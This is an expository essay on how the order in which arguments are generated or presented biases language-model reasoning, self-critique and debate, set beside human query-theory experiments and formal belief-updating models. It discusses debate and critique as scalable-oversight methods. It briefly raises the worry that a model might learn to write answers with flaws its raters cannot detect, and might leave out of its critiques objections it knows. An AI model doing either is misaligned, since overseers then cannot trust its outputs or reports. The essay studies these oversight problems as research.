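# How the order of generated arguments biases AI debate, self-critique and deliberation

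## Where the order of arguments enters AI reasoning and debate

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their reasons before answering a hard question. Each new reason depends on the text already written, so early reasons may influence later ones or the final answer. The same concern arises when a model criticizes its own draft and when several models debate each other. Psychologists have studied a version of this effect in people. Query theory holds that people decide by recalling reasons for each side in turn, and that they recall more reasons for the side they consider first.

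Suppose someone asks a model whether a firm should launch a new product. The model writes five reasons in favor, then two against, and recommends the launch. Starting with the reasons against might have changed nothing, but it could have changed the output in two ways. The model might have come up with four reasons against and only three in favor. This would be *crowding out*, where one side gets fewer or weaker arguments because the other side's came first. Or the model might have written the same seven reasons in the other order and advised against the launch. This would be *position weighting*, where the same argument counts for more or less depending on its place in the sequence.

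Alternatively, the model may have leaned towards the launch before it wrote anything, and so listed more favorable reasons and put them first. The order would then result from the model's answer rather than cause it. Observing which side a model starts with can't rule this out, so an experimenter has to impose the order and see what changes.

### Writing one piece at a time

Nearly all the models in this literature are *autoregressive*: they write text piece by piece, each piece conditioned on all the text before it. The pieces, known as tokens, are words or parts of words. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the standard formula, which is the chain rule of probability:

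$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $w_t$ is the token in position $t$, and $w_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. If a model gives "launch" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "now" a probability of 0.2 after "launch", the probability of "launch now" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The rule works for whole blocks of argument as well. Write $F$ for the reasons in favor and $A$ for the reasons against. Then

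$$p(F, A \mid x) = p(F \mid x)\,p(A \mid F, x) = p(A \mid x)\,p(F \mid A, x)$$

A model can generate the reasons in favor first and then the reasons against, or the reverse. If all the probabilities come from one coherent distribution, both orders produce the same mix of arguments, even when the reasons against depend on the reasons in favor. That dependence alone is therefore not an order effect, which occurs only when the two orders produce different mixes.

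In real models, the probability of the same set of arguments can depend on their order. A text that puts the case in favor first and one that puts it second are different strings, and nothing in ordinary training forces their probabilities to match. *OrderGPT* (Yang, Lyu and Hu, 2026) points out that the chain rule allows any order in principle, but that for a finite model the order determines what context each prediction has, how hard the prediction is, and how errors spread. The paper also analyzes a toy case in which variables form a chain, each linked to its neighbors. It proves that for some such chains, a model of limited capacity does strictly worse when it predicts the variables in random orders than when it follows the chain, even with unlimited data. This result concerns the order of variables in data, not the order of arguments. It gives a reason to expect that order can matter,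 but doesn't indicate which side would benefit.

### Four settings

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. The model bases the first step on the question alone, then writes each later step and the answer with all the earlier text in view. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on policy questions and found that a chain of thought helped much less when the true answer was counterintuitive. The paper suggests that the first step starts from the same intuition that causes the error, and that later steps only partly overcome it. This explanation is an interpretation of accuracy figures. Changing the first step and observing how the rest changes would test it more directly.

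A *draft-critique-revise loop* has explicit stages. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write an answer to a question, then a critique of the answer, then a revised answer based on all three. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same structure for programming problems. The draft always precedes the objections to it and remains in the model's input during revision. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to both answer and critique, so the same knowledge should be available for both tasks. Yet their measurements suggest that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. This bears directly on crowding out, because a critique can omit an objection that the model has the knowledge to make.

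In *collaborative debate*, models exchange and revise answers until they reach a shared one, often by majority vote. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) studies a version in which three models take turns on a multiple-choice question for four rounds, producing twelve messages. The majority answer in the last round is the final answer. Each model sees everything said so far, so only the first message is independent of the others.

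In *judged debate* two debaters defend opposing answers, and a human or another model picks one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, warn against confusing it with the majority-vote kind, which goes by the same name. The original proposal is Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. (In the original they may agree; later experiments usually assign them opposite sides.)
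3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's win is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, so early statements help determine which arguments the judge sees. Order enters again when the judge reads the transcript from top to bottom. Irving and colleagues noted that going first could be a significant advantage or disadvantage, and that experiments could measure the effect.

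### Why anyone wants models to argue

Interest in critique and debate comes largely from a worry about supervision. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their output, and those ratings become unreliable once the output is too hard for the raters to check. A model might then learn to write answers that look good but contain flaws nobody notices. Critiques are meant to point out these flaws. In the summarization experiments of Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws when they had model-written critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), from OpenAI, reported that critic models caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did.

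Debate relies on a stronger assumption, stated by Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a judge weaker than both debaters could still reach the truth. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%. Results for model judges varied. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

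Both methods need the decisive objection to be written down and then given proper weight. Crowding out can keep it from being written, and position weighting can give it the wrong weight.

### Three kinds of order

"Order" can mean three things here. *Generation order* is the order in which a person or model produces arguments. *Presentation order* is the order in which a reader or judge sees the finished arguments. *Speaking order* is the order in which debaters take turns, and it can affect the other two. In the product case, generation order and presentation order are the same, because the model reads its own reasons in the order it wrote them.

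Debates can at least partly separate the effect of argument order on the debaters from its effect on the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared *sequential turns*, in which the second speaker sees the first speaker's current argument, with *simultaneous turns*, in which neither sees the other's. Simultaneous turns stop an opening argument from shaping the reply in the same round. But the judge still saw the debaters in a fixed order, because the one named Alice always appeared above the one named Bob in the transcript with both kinds of turn.

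A footnote in the same paper shows how easily two different tests can be confused. An earlier study by Khan and colleagues had checked for bias with an *order swap*, which keeps the same debates but changes the order in which the judge sees them. Kenton and colleagues used a *role swap*, generating new debates for the reversed order. An order swap can detect only position weighting, since the words stay the same. A role swap lets the arguments change as well, so any difference might come from position weighting, the changed arguments, or both. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction for collaborative debate, separating the rearrangement of viewpoints that models wrote independently from a change in who speaks first, which alters what the later speakers write.

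### Telling the two effects apart

To look for crowding out in the launch example, an experimenter would run the model many times, telling it to start with the case in favor in half the runs and the case against in the other half, and then count the reasons on each side. Psychologists already do much the same with people. Columbia Business School offers a tool for *aspect listing*, in which participants type their thoughts one at a time while deciding and can later rate how strongly each thought supports each option.

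Merely counting the arguments on each side can mislead. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) catalogs ways in which a model's reasoning goes wrong when it favors one option. Sometimes the text lists only the advantages of the chosen option. Other times it mentions a drawback but dismisses it as "manageable" or "minor" without giving grounds. A count would catch the first problem but miss the second, because the text does include a reason against the option. Someone therefore has to rate the quality of the arguments too, preferably without knowing which side came first.

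Measuring position weighting requires a different test, one that compares verdicts on a fixed set of reasons as their order changes. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) did this with logic puzzles built from witnesses' statements. Shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. Both models are old now, but the results show that reordering can affect models in opposite directions.

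The two measurements work best together. Suppose a model writes five reasons for a launch and two against when it starts with the case in favor, but three for and four against when it starts with the case against, and its advice flips too. A fresh copy of the model can then judge each list in both orders, giving four verdicts. If it recommends launching on the five-to-two list and not launching on the three-to-four list, regardless of order, the difference came from what the model wrote. If its advice flips whenever a list is reversed, position is responsible. Real results may well show both effects.

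Reasons written in sequence tend to depend on each other ("even so", "despite the strong demand"), and reversing them can make them nonsensical, so each reason in a fixed-set test has to make sense on its own. Order effects can also cancel out. The side that goes first might get more reasons, while *recency*, the greater influence of the latest items (the opposite of *primacy*), gives extra weight to the side that goes last. The final advice would then look stable despite both biases.

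### What an ideal reasoner would do

The order in which someone receives a fixed body of evidence should not affect what they conclude. The philosopher Thomas Kelly calls this the Commutativity of Evidence Principle in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, and illustrates it with someone who consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree. If a dogmatist believes the first and dismisses the second, their view depends on which one they happened to consult first, perhaps because that office was nearer, which seems plainly unreasonable. In probability theory too, updating on one piece of evidence and then another gives the same result as updating in the reverse order, as *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) sets out.

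Language models often reach different conclusions when they get the same evidence in a different order. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave the same observations in different orders to a language model and to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function. The Gaussian process reached the same final state every time, but the language model's final state could change with the order.

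Not every such difference is a mistake. "Alice is sick" followed by "Bob visits Alice" suggests that Bob is kind, while the reverse order suggests that he made Alice sick. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reorderings that leave the task unchanged from those that alter its meaning. Reordering a list of reasons can do either. If the reader has been told that the most important reasons come first, giving the early ones more weight is following the instructions.

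The principle also has a limit that matters more for this subject. It covers only a given set of evidence, not how that set came about. Kelly argues that early evidence can legitimately change which total evidence a person ends up with, because it affects what they go on to look for and think of. In Kelly's paper, this happens because people who already hold a view work harder on evidence against it and find alternative explanations that weaken its force. The same point applies when early arguments crowd out later ones, though Kelly doesn't describe that mechanism. A reasoner could weigh five reasons against two flawlessly, with no position weighting, and still give bad advice because three good objections never got written down.

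Whether that reasoner is at fault depends on whether they know their evidence is skewed. Kelly imagines hearing about a man named Leopold from a single informant who passes on only the unflattering facts. A low opinion of Leopold is reasonable while the listener is unaware of the filtering, but not if the listener finds out and fails to adjust. By the same logic, a firm that knows its model tends to generate too few arguments for whichever side comes second should not take a count of five to two at face value. How much to discount it depends on the size of the shortfall, which only experiments can measure.

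## Human experiments on which reasons are listed first

People usually ask for more money to sell a coffee mug they own than they would pay to buy the same mug. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, and query theory began as an explanation of it. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007 that owners first search their memories for reasons to keep the mug, while non-owners first search for reasons to keep their money, and that each group comes up with more of the reasons it looks for first.

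Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, applied the theory to decisions about waiting and stated it as four assumptions:

1. People break a choice into separate questions to memory, called queries. Someone who could get a bigger gift certificate by waiting might ask "Why take it now?" and "Why wait?", usually without putting either question into words.
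2. They run the queries one after another, beginning with the case for the status quo, which is whatever they will get if they do nothing.
3. The second query brings back less than the first because of *output interference*: recalling some items makes related items harder to recall afterwards.
4. The choice follows the balance of the reasons that came to mind.

The third assumption amounts to crowding out, and the theory doesn't also need position weighting. Some later statements of the theory are less precise about this. For example, *Memory retrieval processes help explain the incumbency advantage* (Spälti, Brandt and Zeelenberg, 2017) describes early information as richer and more plentiful, and therefore as weighing more heavily in the decision.

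### Why recalling one reason might block another

The evidence for output interference comes from experiments with memorized lists. In a typical experiment, people learn pairs such as fruit–orange and fruit–banana, along with pairs from other categories. They then practice recalling only some of the fruits. On a final test, they do worse on the unpracticed fruits than on words from categories they never practiced. Both sets of words have gone unrehearsed for the same time, so ordinary fading can't explain the gap. Practicing some fruits must have made the others harder to recall.

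Weber and colleagues draw on two explanations from this research. The first is inhibition, in which recalling "orange" suppresses competitors such as "banana" and leaves them harder to recall. The second is intrusion, in which items already recalled keep coming back to mind and interfere with the search for the rest.

In a memory study, the experimenter picks which items people recall first, and people have learned the list shortly before. A decision maker comes up with the first question alone and draws on knowledge that may be years old. Weber and colleagues acknowledge these differences but treat the two processes as similar. The decision experiments have to show whether a reason to wait competes with a reason not to wait, as two fruits on a word list do.

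### How researchers record and score reasons

Aspect listing is meant to reveal the silent queries. After listing their reasons, participants label each one by the side it supports. In a choice between two options, a reason against one counts as a reason for the other. In the first gift-certificate experiment, participants' labels agreed closely with those of raters who didn't know each person's condition (average correlation 0.88).

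Researchers then reduce each list to two numbers. The first is an order score, whose full name is the standardized median rank difference:

$$\text{order score} = \frac{2\,(M_{\text{against}} - M_{\text{for}})}{n}$$

Here $M_{\text{for}}$ and $M_{\text{against}}$ are the median positions of the reasons for and against an option, and $n$ is the number of reasons. In the list *for, for, for, against, against*, the reasons for are in positions 1, 2 and 3 (median 2) and the reasons against are in positions 4 and 5 (median 4.5). The score is 2(4.5 − 2)/5 = 1, the maximum. Listing both reasons against first gives −1, and alternating (*for, against, for, against, for*) gives 0.

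The second number, a content score, is the number of reasons for minus the number against, divided by the total. For the same list it is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. The order and content scores can therefore, in principle, differ a great deal.

The order score and the content score differ much less in practice, because the lists are short. Spälti and colleagues' participants gave about three reasons each, and many gave reasons for one side only. A one-sided list has no median position for the missing side, so the researchers placed an imaginary opposing reason at the end, which makes the order score exactly 1 or −1. In their third experiment, only 31 of 713 people scored anything else, and the correlation between the order and content scores was 0.91. With data like that, the order score adds little to the content score. We also can't tell from either score whether the first reasons crowded out the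 others or the person had nothing to say for the other side to begin with.

### Mugs and gift certificates

In the mug experiments of Johnson, Häubl and Keinan, sellers put a price on a mug they owned, while choosers decided between receiving a mug or cash. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but sellers valued the mug more highly, a difference known as the endowment effect. Sellers first listed reasons that raised the mug's value, while choosers first listed reasons that lowered it. In a further experiment, the researchers had people list their reasons in the reverse order. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) report in *Partitioning Default Effects* that this eliminated the endowment effect, while Spälti and colleagues describe the effect as reduced.

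The gift-certificate experiments of Weber and colleagues concern a similar puzzle. People demand a lot of extra money to put off a reward, but give up much less to get a later reward sooner. In Experiment 1, half of 176 online volunteers (the delay condition) learned that they might receive a $50 Amazon certificate that day, and could choose a larger one in three months instead. The other half (the acceleration condition) learned that they might receive a $75 certificate in three months, and could choose a smaller one that day instead. One participant, whom the researchers had picked at random in advance, would actually receive a certificate. Everyone listed their thoughts, then made a series of choices that revealed the point at which they were indifferent between the earlier and later certificates.

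The researchers converted this point into a yearly discount factor, the amount today that a person treats as equal to $1 in a year:

$$\delta = \left(\frac{x_1}{x_2}\right)^{1/(t_2 - t_1)}$$

Here $x_1$ is the amount received today and $x_2$ is the amount received $t_2 - t_1$ years later that the person finds equally good. Suppose someone is indifferent between $50 today and $62.50 in three months. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the exponent is 4 and the discount factor is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A lower discount factor means more impatience.

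The average was 0.34 in the delay condition and 0.57 in the acceleration condition. People in the delay condition tended to list reasons for taking the certificate that day first (an order score of +0.22), while people in the acceleration condition tended to list them later (−0.18). These reasons made up 39% of thoughts in the delay condition and 28% in the acceleration condition, a difference of less than half a thought per person, since people listed an average of 3.6 thoughts.

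In Experiment 2, the researchers controlled the order by asking 112 new volunteers, in separate prompts, for reasons to take the smaller certificate that day and reasons to take the larger one later. Half of each group answered the prompts in the order that Experiment 1 suggested was natural for them, and half in the reverse order. The natural order reproduced the asymmetry, with averages of 0.28 for delay and 0.63 for acceleration. With the order reversed, the averages were 0.41 and 0.48, which did not differ significantly. Each prompt also drew relatively more reasons when it came first, although the total number of thoughts, 4.8 on average, didn't depend on the order.

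The change from 0.28 to 0.41 in the delay condition is substantial in money terms. Weber and colleagues calculate that a person offered $100,000 in three months would accept $72,740 today at the lower discount factor and $80,020 at the higher one.

Experiment 3 tested for the memory effect without asking for reasons. Eighty-nine volunteers made the same choices as in Experiment 1. About half of them then saw 20 short sentences and pressed a key as fast as they could to show whether each was a thought about a decision like theirs. Ten sentences were common thoughts about the certificates, such as "waiting is bad", and ten came from other decisions, such as "the mug is dusty". If the early query suppresses reasons on the other side, people should take longer to recognize those reasons. As predicted, people in the delay condition were faster than those in the acceleration condition to recognize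 reasons for taking the certificate that day, and slower to recognize reasons for waiting (p = 0.027 for the interaction).

The result fits output interference, but it comes from only about 45 people, who took the test after making their choice. Choosing the immediate certificate could itself have made the reasons for it easier to recognize. Weber and colleagues also accept that difficulty switching between tasks might produce the same pattern.

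### Light bulbs, carbon charges and incumbents

Dinner and colleagues asked whether query theory could explain why people so often stay with a default option. Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted their remodeled home with 18 light bulbs, either incandescent ($9 in total) or efficient compact fluorescent ($54), and was offering to swap them for the other kind without charging for labor. In the first experiment, with 190 participants after exclusions, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were installed, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were. People listed more reasons for the installed kind and listed them earlier. In the third experiment, the researchers told participants which kind of bulb to give reasons for first. The gap between the two default conditions was 39 percentage points when people started with reasons for the installed bulbs, and a nonsignificant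 7 points when they started with reasons for the other kind.

Which side people start with can also depend on their political party. Spälti and colleagues cite earlier work that offered people otherwise identical products with or without a surcharge for carbon emissions, labeled a "tax" for some participants and an "offset" for others. The label made little difference to Democrats, but Republicans were much less willing to pay the surcharge when it was called a tax, and under that label they tended to list reasons for the cheaper product first.

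Spälti and colleagues showed participants profiles of two invented mayoral candidates and randomly labeled one the incumbent. Among 256 participants, the label shifted preferences toward the incumbent by 0.74 standard deviations, and people listed more reasons for the incumbent and listed them earlier. The third experiment added a liberal position to one profile and a conservative position to the other. When the incumbent shared the participant's politics, the incumbency advantage grew to 1.71 standard deviations. When the challenger did, people favored the challenger and listed reasons for the challenger first.

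Spälti and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people begin with the most relevant cue. The result would fit equally well if people start with reasons for the candidate they already prefer. A Democrat, for example, probably leans towards the candidate who supports abortion rights without having to search memory for long.

In their second experiment, unlike the others, participants who followed an imposed order gave exactly two reasons for each candidate, so the side listed first could not benefit from having more reasons. Starting with the incumbent still raised the incumbent's advantage from 0.75 to 1.48 standard deviations, and starting with the challenger lowered it to 0.49. The effect must therefore have come from the weight people gave the reasons or from the quality of the reasons. Position weighting would explain it, and so would crowding out if the second pair of reasons was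 weaker than the first. Blind ratings of the reasons would help separate the two explanations.

### Reading the reversed-order results

Researchers often describe reversed listing as eliminating a bias. A comparison of the three sets of experiments suggests a more complicated picture.

| Experiments | What the figure measures | No imposed order | Usual side first | Other side first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
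| Weber and colleagues | Gap in yearly discount factor between acceleration and delay | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Dinner and colleagues | Gap in bulb choice between the two defaults | 24 points | 39 points | 7 points |
| Spälti and colleagues | Preference for the incumbent, in standard deviations | 0.75 | 1.48 | 0.49 |

In each case, imposing the usual order produced a larger bias than letting people list reasons freely. Reversing the order therefore looks more effective when compared with the usual order than with free listing. It cut the incumbent's advantage by two thirds relative to the usual order, but by only about a third relative to free listing. Only Spälti and colleagues ran all three conditions in the same experiment, so the first two rows compare different samples.

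In the gift-certificate experiment, listing reasons to wait first raised the average discount factor from 0.28 to 0.41 in the delay condition and from 0.48 to 0.63 in the acceleration condition. The effect of order was about the same in both conditions, roughly 0.14.

With the listing order held fixed, the asymmetry between the delay and acceleration groups is nearly as large as the 0.23 in Experiment 1. When reasons for taking the certificate that day came first, the averages were 0.28 for delay and 0.48 for acceleration, a difference of 0.20. When reasons to wait came first, they were 0.41 and 0.63, a difference of 0.22. In the reversed condition, the effects of order and framing worked in opposite directions and almost canceled out, so the asymmetry disappeared from the averages even though framing still had an effect.

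With about 28 people per cell, these figures are imprecise. The order in which people listed reasons affected what they chose, but it is much less clear that order explains why delay and acceleration differ. Weber and colleagues suggest that people may have silently run the usual queries before following the instructions, which would leave some of that difference in place. Any cause unrelated to queries would also have this effect.

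### Did the reasons come before the choice?

Like the model in the launch example, people in the free-listing experiments might have leaned towards one option before listing anything, then written reasons to justify it. Query theory predicts the same list, but on that theory the reasons lead to the choice.

Researchers have tried to address this with mediation analysis. They estimate how much the framing affects the choice, then add the listed reasons to the regression and see how much of the effect remains. In the first gift-certificate experiment, the coefficient for the framing fell from 0.34 to 0.26, so the reasons accounted for about a quarter of the effect. But the coefficient would also fall if the framing changed the preference and the preference then produced the reasons.

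In the second light-bulb study by Dinner and colleagues, 126 participants chose a bulb first and listed their reasons afterwards. The reasons were at least as closely related to the choice as in the first study, where people had listed them beforehand. When the researchers split people by the content of their lists, 3.3% of one half and 70.6% of the other had chosen incandescent bulbs, compared with 6.2% and 53.6% in the first study. The mediation analysis again found that the content of the reasons mediated the effect of the default. But the participants wrote these reasons after choosing, so writing them cannot have caused the choice. The reasons may be a faithful record of earlier thoughts, as query theory holds, or they may be justifications, and the analysis gives the same result in either case.

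There is also a limit to how much of the effect order could explain. In Spälti and colleagues' first experiment, the incumbent label shifted preferences by 0.74 standard deviations but the order score by only 0.35. If the label affected preferences only through the order score, and the relation were linear, it could not have shifted preferences by more than 0.35 standard deviations. Taken at face value, these figures imply that more than half of the incumbent's advantage did not come through order, though the share due to order may be higher because the score is a crude measure of people's thinking.

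Imposing the order deals with the direction of causation, but participants asked first for reasons to wait might infer that the experimenter thinks waiting is wise. This hint is weaker than in "consider the opposite" instructions because everyone answers both prompts, but the order could still convey it. Researchers could test this by telling participants that a coin toss set the order, which should shrink the effect if it comes from guessing what the experimenter wants but not if it comes from memory.

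Participants who don't comply are a more serious problem. Spälti and colleagues dropped 100 people who ignored the listing instructions, about 28% of those who had received them and passed the other checks. The people most likely to ignore an instruction to start with the challenger are presumably those who strongly favor the incumbent. Removing them lowers support for the incumbent in the reversed condition, and removing the challenger's keenest supporters from the other condition raises it there, even if listing reasons changes nobody's mind. Both exclusions push the result towards the theory's prediction.

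In the carbon experiments, fewer than half of the Republicans told to start with reasons for paying the "tax" managed to do so. The remedy is to analyze everyone by the instructions they received, whether or not they followed them. This gives a smaller estimate but keeps the groups comparable.

### Replications and rival explanations

The reversed-listing result has appeared in several kinds of decision. *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses* (2011) extended the gift-certificate design to losses, such as bills that people could pay sooner or later. Listing reasons for the default first reproduced the differences between delay and acceleration, while listing reasons for the alternative first removed them for both gains and losses. *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* used the well-known problem of choosing between two programs to fight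 a disease. People prefer the safer program when the description counts lives saved and the riskier one when it counts deaths, even though the outcomes are the same. Manipulating the first arguments weakened this effect but did not eliminate it.

The broadest summary is *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025), which combined the results of 27 papers. Johnson and Weber, two of its four authors, helped originate the theory. Across 11,202 participants, how a choice was framed shifted the order of reasons by 0.34 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, with the average person in one condition scoring higher than about 63% of people in the other. The order and content of the reasons partly mediated the effect of framing on choice. Manipulating the order reduced that effect from 0.92 standard deviations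 to 0.39, with each estimate based on about 1,700 participants.

The reduction is large, and pooling makes it unlikely to be a chance result from one small sample. But pooling can't correct a flaw that the original experiments share, such as dropping people who didn't follow the listing instructions. The remaining 0.39 is also consistent with the regrouped gift-certificate figures. In both cases, changing the order offsets much of the framing effect, but something else also contributes to it.

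The obvious explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. It belongs to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value outcomes, and doesn't involve a search through memory. People asked to wait for a certificate they expected today may experience the delay as a loss and so demand a lot in return, while people offered a certificate earlier than expected experience a gain and give up less for it.

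Weber and colleagues reply that prospect theory describes choices without specifying the mental process behind them, so query theory could be the process that produces loss aversion. They also argue that if loss aversion were just losses hurting more, the order in which people list reasons should make no difference, and in Experiment 2 it did. This is a good argument against loss aversion as the whole explanation, but loss aversion could still be part of it. People might feel the loss and also be swayed by whatever they listed first, and the regrouped averages look like two separate influences adding up.

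Dinner and colleagues tested two other explanations of default effects, that people keep the default to save effort and that they take it as a recommendation. Neither the time people took to decide nor their agreement with statements about following the contractor's wishes predicted whether they kept the installed bulbs. Their ratings of whether the default was "easier to choose" did predict it in the second experiment, but not once the analysis included the reasons they listed. Dinner and colleagues still expect effort to matter when deciding takes real work, and perceived recommendations to matter when a choice has social significance.

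Recency can't explain the results of experiments that imposed the order of the lists. Participants chose soon after finishing the second list, when those reasons were freshest, but their choices shifted towards the side they had listed first. Not every task that presents evidence in sequence favors the first items, and the belief-adjustment model predicts a recency effect in some of these tasks.

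### What carries over to a model that can reread its text

A language model's earlier text remains part of its input, up to a length limit, and its knowledge is stored in numerical parameters that normally don't change while it writes. Listing five reasons for a launch therefore doesn't erase or suppress its stored knowledge of the risks. If the model then lists only two reasons against the launch, forgetting in the human sense can't be the cause.

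Some explanations in the human research don't require forgetting. One is that each item brings similar items to mind. *Sequential consumer choice as multi-cued retrieval* found that similarity to the last choice affected what online grocery shoppers picked next and how quickly, so their purchases came in clusters. A list of reasons could work in the same way, with a point about strong demand leading to one about market growth and then to one about revenue. In a model, the text already written would be the cue. The closest human parallel would then be intrusion, in which earlier items interfere because they are too available.

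Weber and colleagues also mention that people's stopping rules may lead them to give up sooner on the second list than on the first. A model could do the same if its training texts usually make one side's case at length and then deal briefly with the objections. If the model only stops early, asking for five reasons on each side should restore the missing objections, and they should be as strong as when the model lists objections first. If the earlier reasons steer what it generates next, the model would still supply five objections, but they would be weaker or closer in topic to the case in favor than when it lists objections first.

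If a model already leans towards a launch, making it start with the case against might produce balanced advice only because the effect of order happens to offset the lean. Reversing the order seems to have evened out the gift-certificate choices in the same way. The same instruction would correct too little on a question where the model leans more strongly, and too much where it leans less.

Experiments on models can avoid some weaknesses of experiments on people. A person who has listed reasons in one order can't undo that, so psychologists have to compare different people, sometimes fewer than 30 per condition. Researchers can restart a model from the same prompt hundreds of times for each order. They can also keep every run in the analysis, including runs where the model ignores the instruction about which side to start with.

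## Formal models of order effects and tests of their predictions

Query theory explains which reasons come to mind but has no equation for how people combine them. Most formal models of order effects start with the arguments already available. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model describes how people revise an opinion as evidence arrives, and it usually predicts an advantage for the latest item. Recent theorems derive an advantage for the earliest text from the way language models process their input. In feature debate, a game between two strategic debaters, the last speaker has the advantage.

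### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the full model in 1992. It treats belief revision as a series of adjustments: a person starts from their current belief, reads one piece of evidence, and moves up or down from there. When people judge each item as supporting or opposing a claim, the update rule is

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\, s_k$$

Here $S_k$ is the belief after item $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s_k$ is the strength of the item, from −1 to 1. The weight $w_k$ depends on the current belief:

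$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if the item is negative} \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if the item is positive} \end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. The two weights express the contrast assumption that as a belief gets stronger, negative information lowers it more and positive information raises it less (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

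Suppose an executive gives a product launch a 0.5 chance of success, is fully sensitive to both positive and negative evidence, and reads two reports with strengths +0.5 and −0.5.

- With the favorable report first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, then falls to 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.
- With the unfavorable report first, it falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, then rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

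The later report has the larger effect in both orders, because the earlier one has moved the belief to a point where the opposing report changes it more. For a positive item of strength $p$ and a negative one of strength $n$, a little algebra gives a gap of $\alpha\beta pn$ between the two orders, whatever the starting belief. In the example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Under this rule, order has no effect when all the evidence points the same way. Each positive item closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1, and each negative item removes a fixed fraction of the belief. When all the items are of one kind, the fractions left after each update multiply to the same result in any order.

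The recency in the example depends on revising after every item, which Hogarth and Einhorn call step-by-step processing. In end-of-sequence processing, people anchor on the earliest evidence and make one adjustment for everything that follows. If that adjustment is too small, the result is primacy. Asking for an opinion after each item forces people to work step by step. If they are asked only once, at the end, they can do either. The model predicts that they will wait until the end if the items are few and simple, but work step by step if the items are complex, which again produces recency.

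Long sequences also push towards primacy, because attention fades. If the executive gives the second report only half the weight it would have had if it came first, the final belief is 0.5625 with the favorable report first and 0.4375 with it second, so the favorable report now helps more when it comes first. With these numbers, the effect switches from recency to primacy when the second report gets less than two-thirds of its full weight.

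The model has no numerical threshold for a "complex" item or a "long" sequence, so a researcher who finds unexpected recency can decide afterwards that the task must have been complex. Its firmest predictions are recency for mixed evidence with a judgment after each item, and no order effect for one-sided evidence.

### What people do, and what language models do

Experiments on people have repeatedly found the predicted recency effect. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), participants gave more weight to the later of two conflicting items, and the effect was larger when the items differed more in strength, as the product $pn$ implies. Training participants to understand the task did not remove the effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) studied recency in professional auditors. In *A pragmatic account of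 the weak evidence effect*, Barnett (2021) used a setup closer to a debate. Two speakers with opposite interests each showed one piece of evidence, and participants responded after each piece. Participants gave more weight to the second speaker's evidence.

Recency alone doesn't confirm the contrast assumption, because simpler rules also produce it. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes one in which people follow Bayes' rule except that they underweight what they already believed. In log-odds, where an ideal reasoner just adds up the evidence, the rule is

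$$L_k = \omega_1 L_{k-1} + \omega_2 e_k$$

Here $L_k$ is the belief in log-odds and $e_k$ is the new evidence. If $\omega_1 = 1$, order makes no difference, even if the person over- or underreacts to each new item. If $\omega_1 = 0.8$ and $\omega_2 = 1$, a person who starts at even odds ends at −0.2 after evidence of +1 then −1, and at +0.2 after the reverse order. The two theories make different predictions when all the evidence points the same way. With items of strength +1 and +2, underweighting the prior gives 2.8 when the stronger item comes last and 2.6 when it comes first, whereas the belief-adjustment rule predicts no difference.

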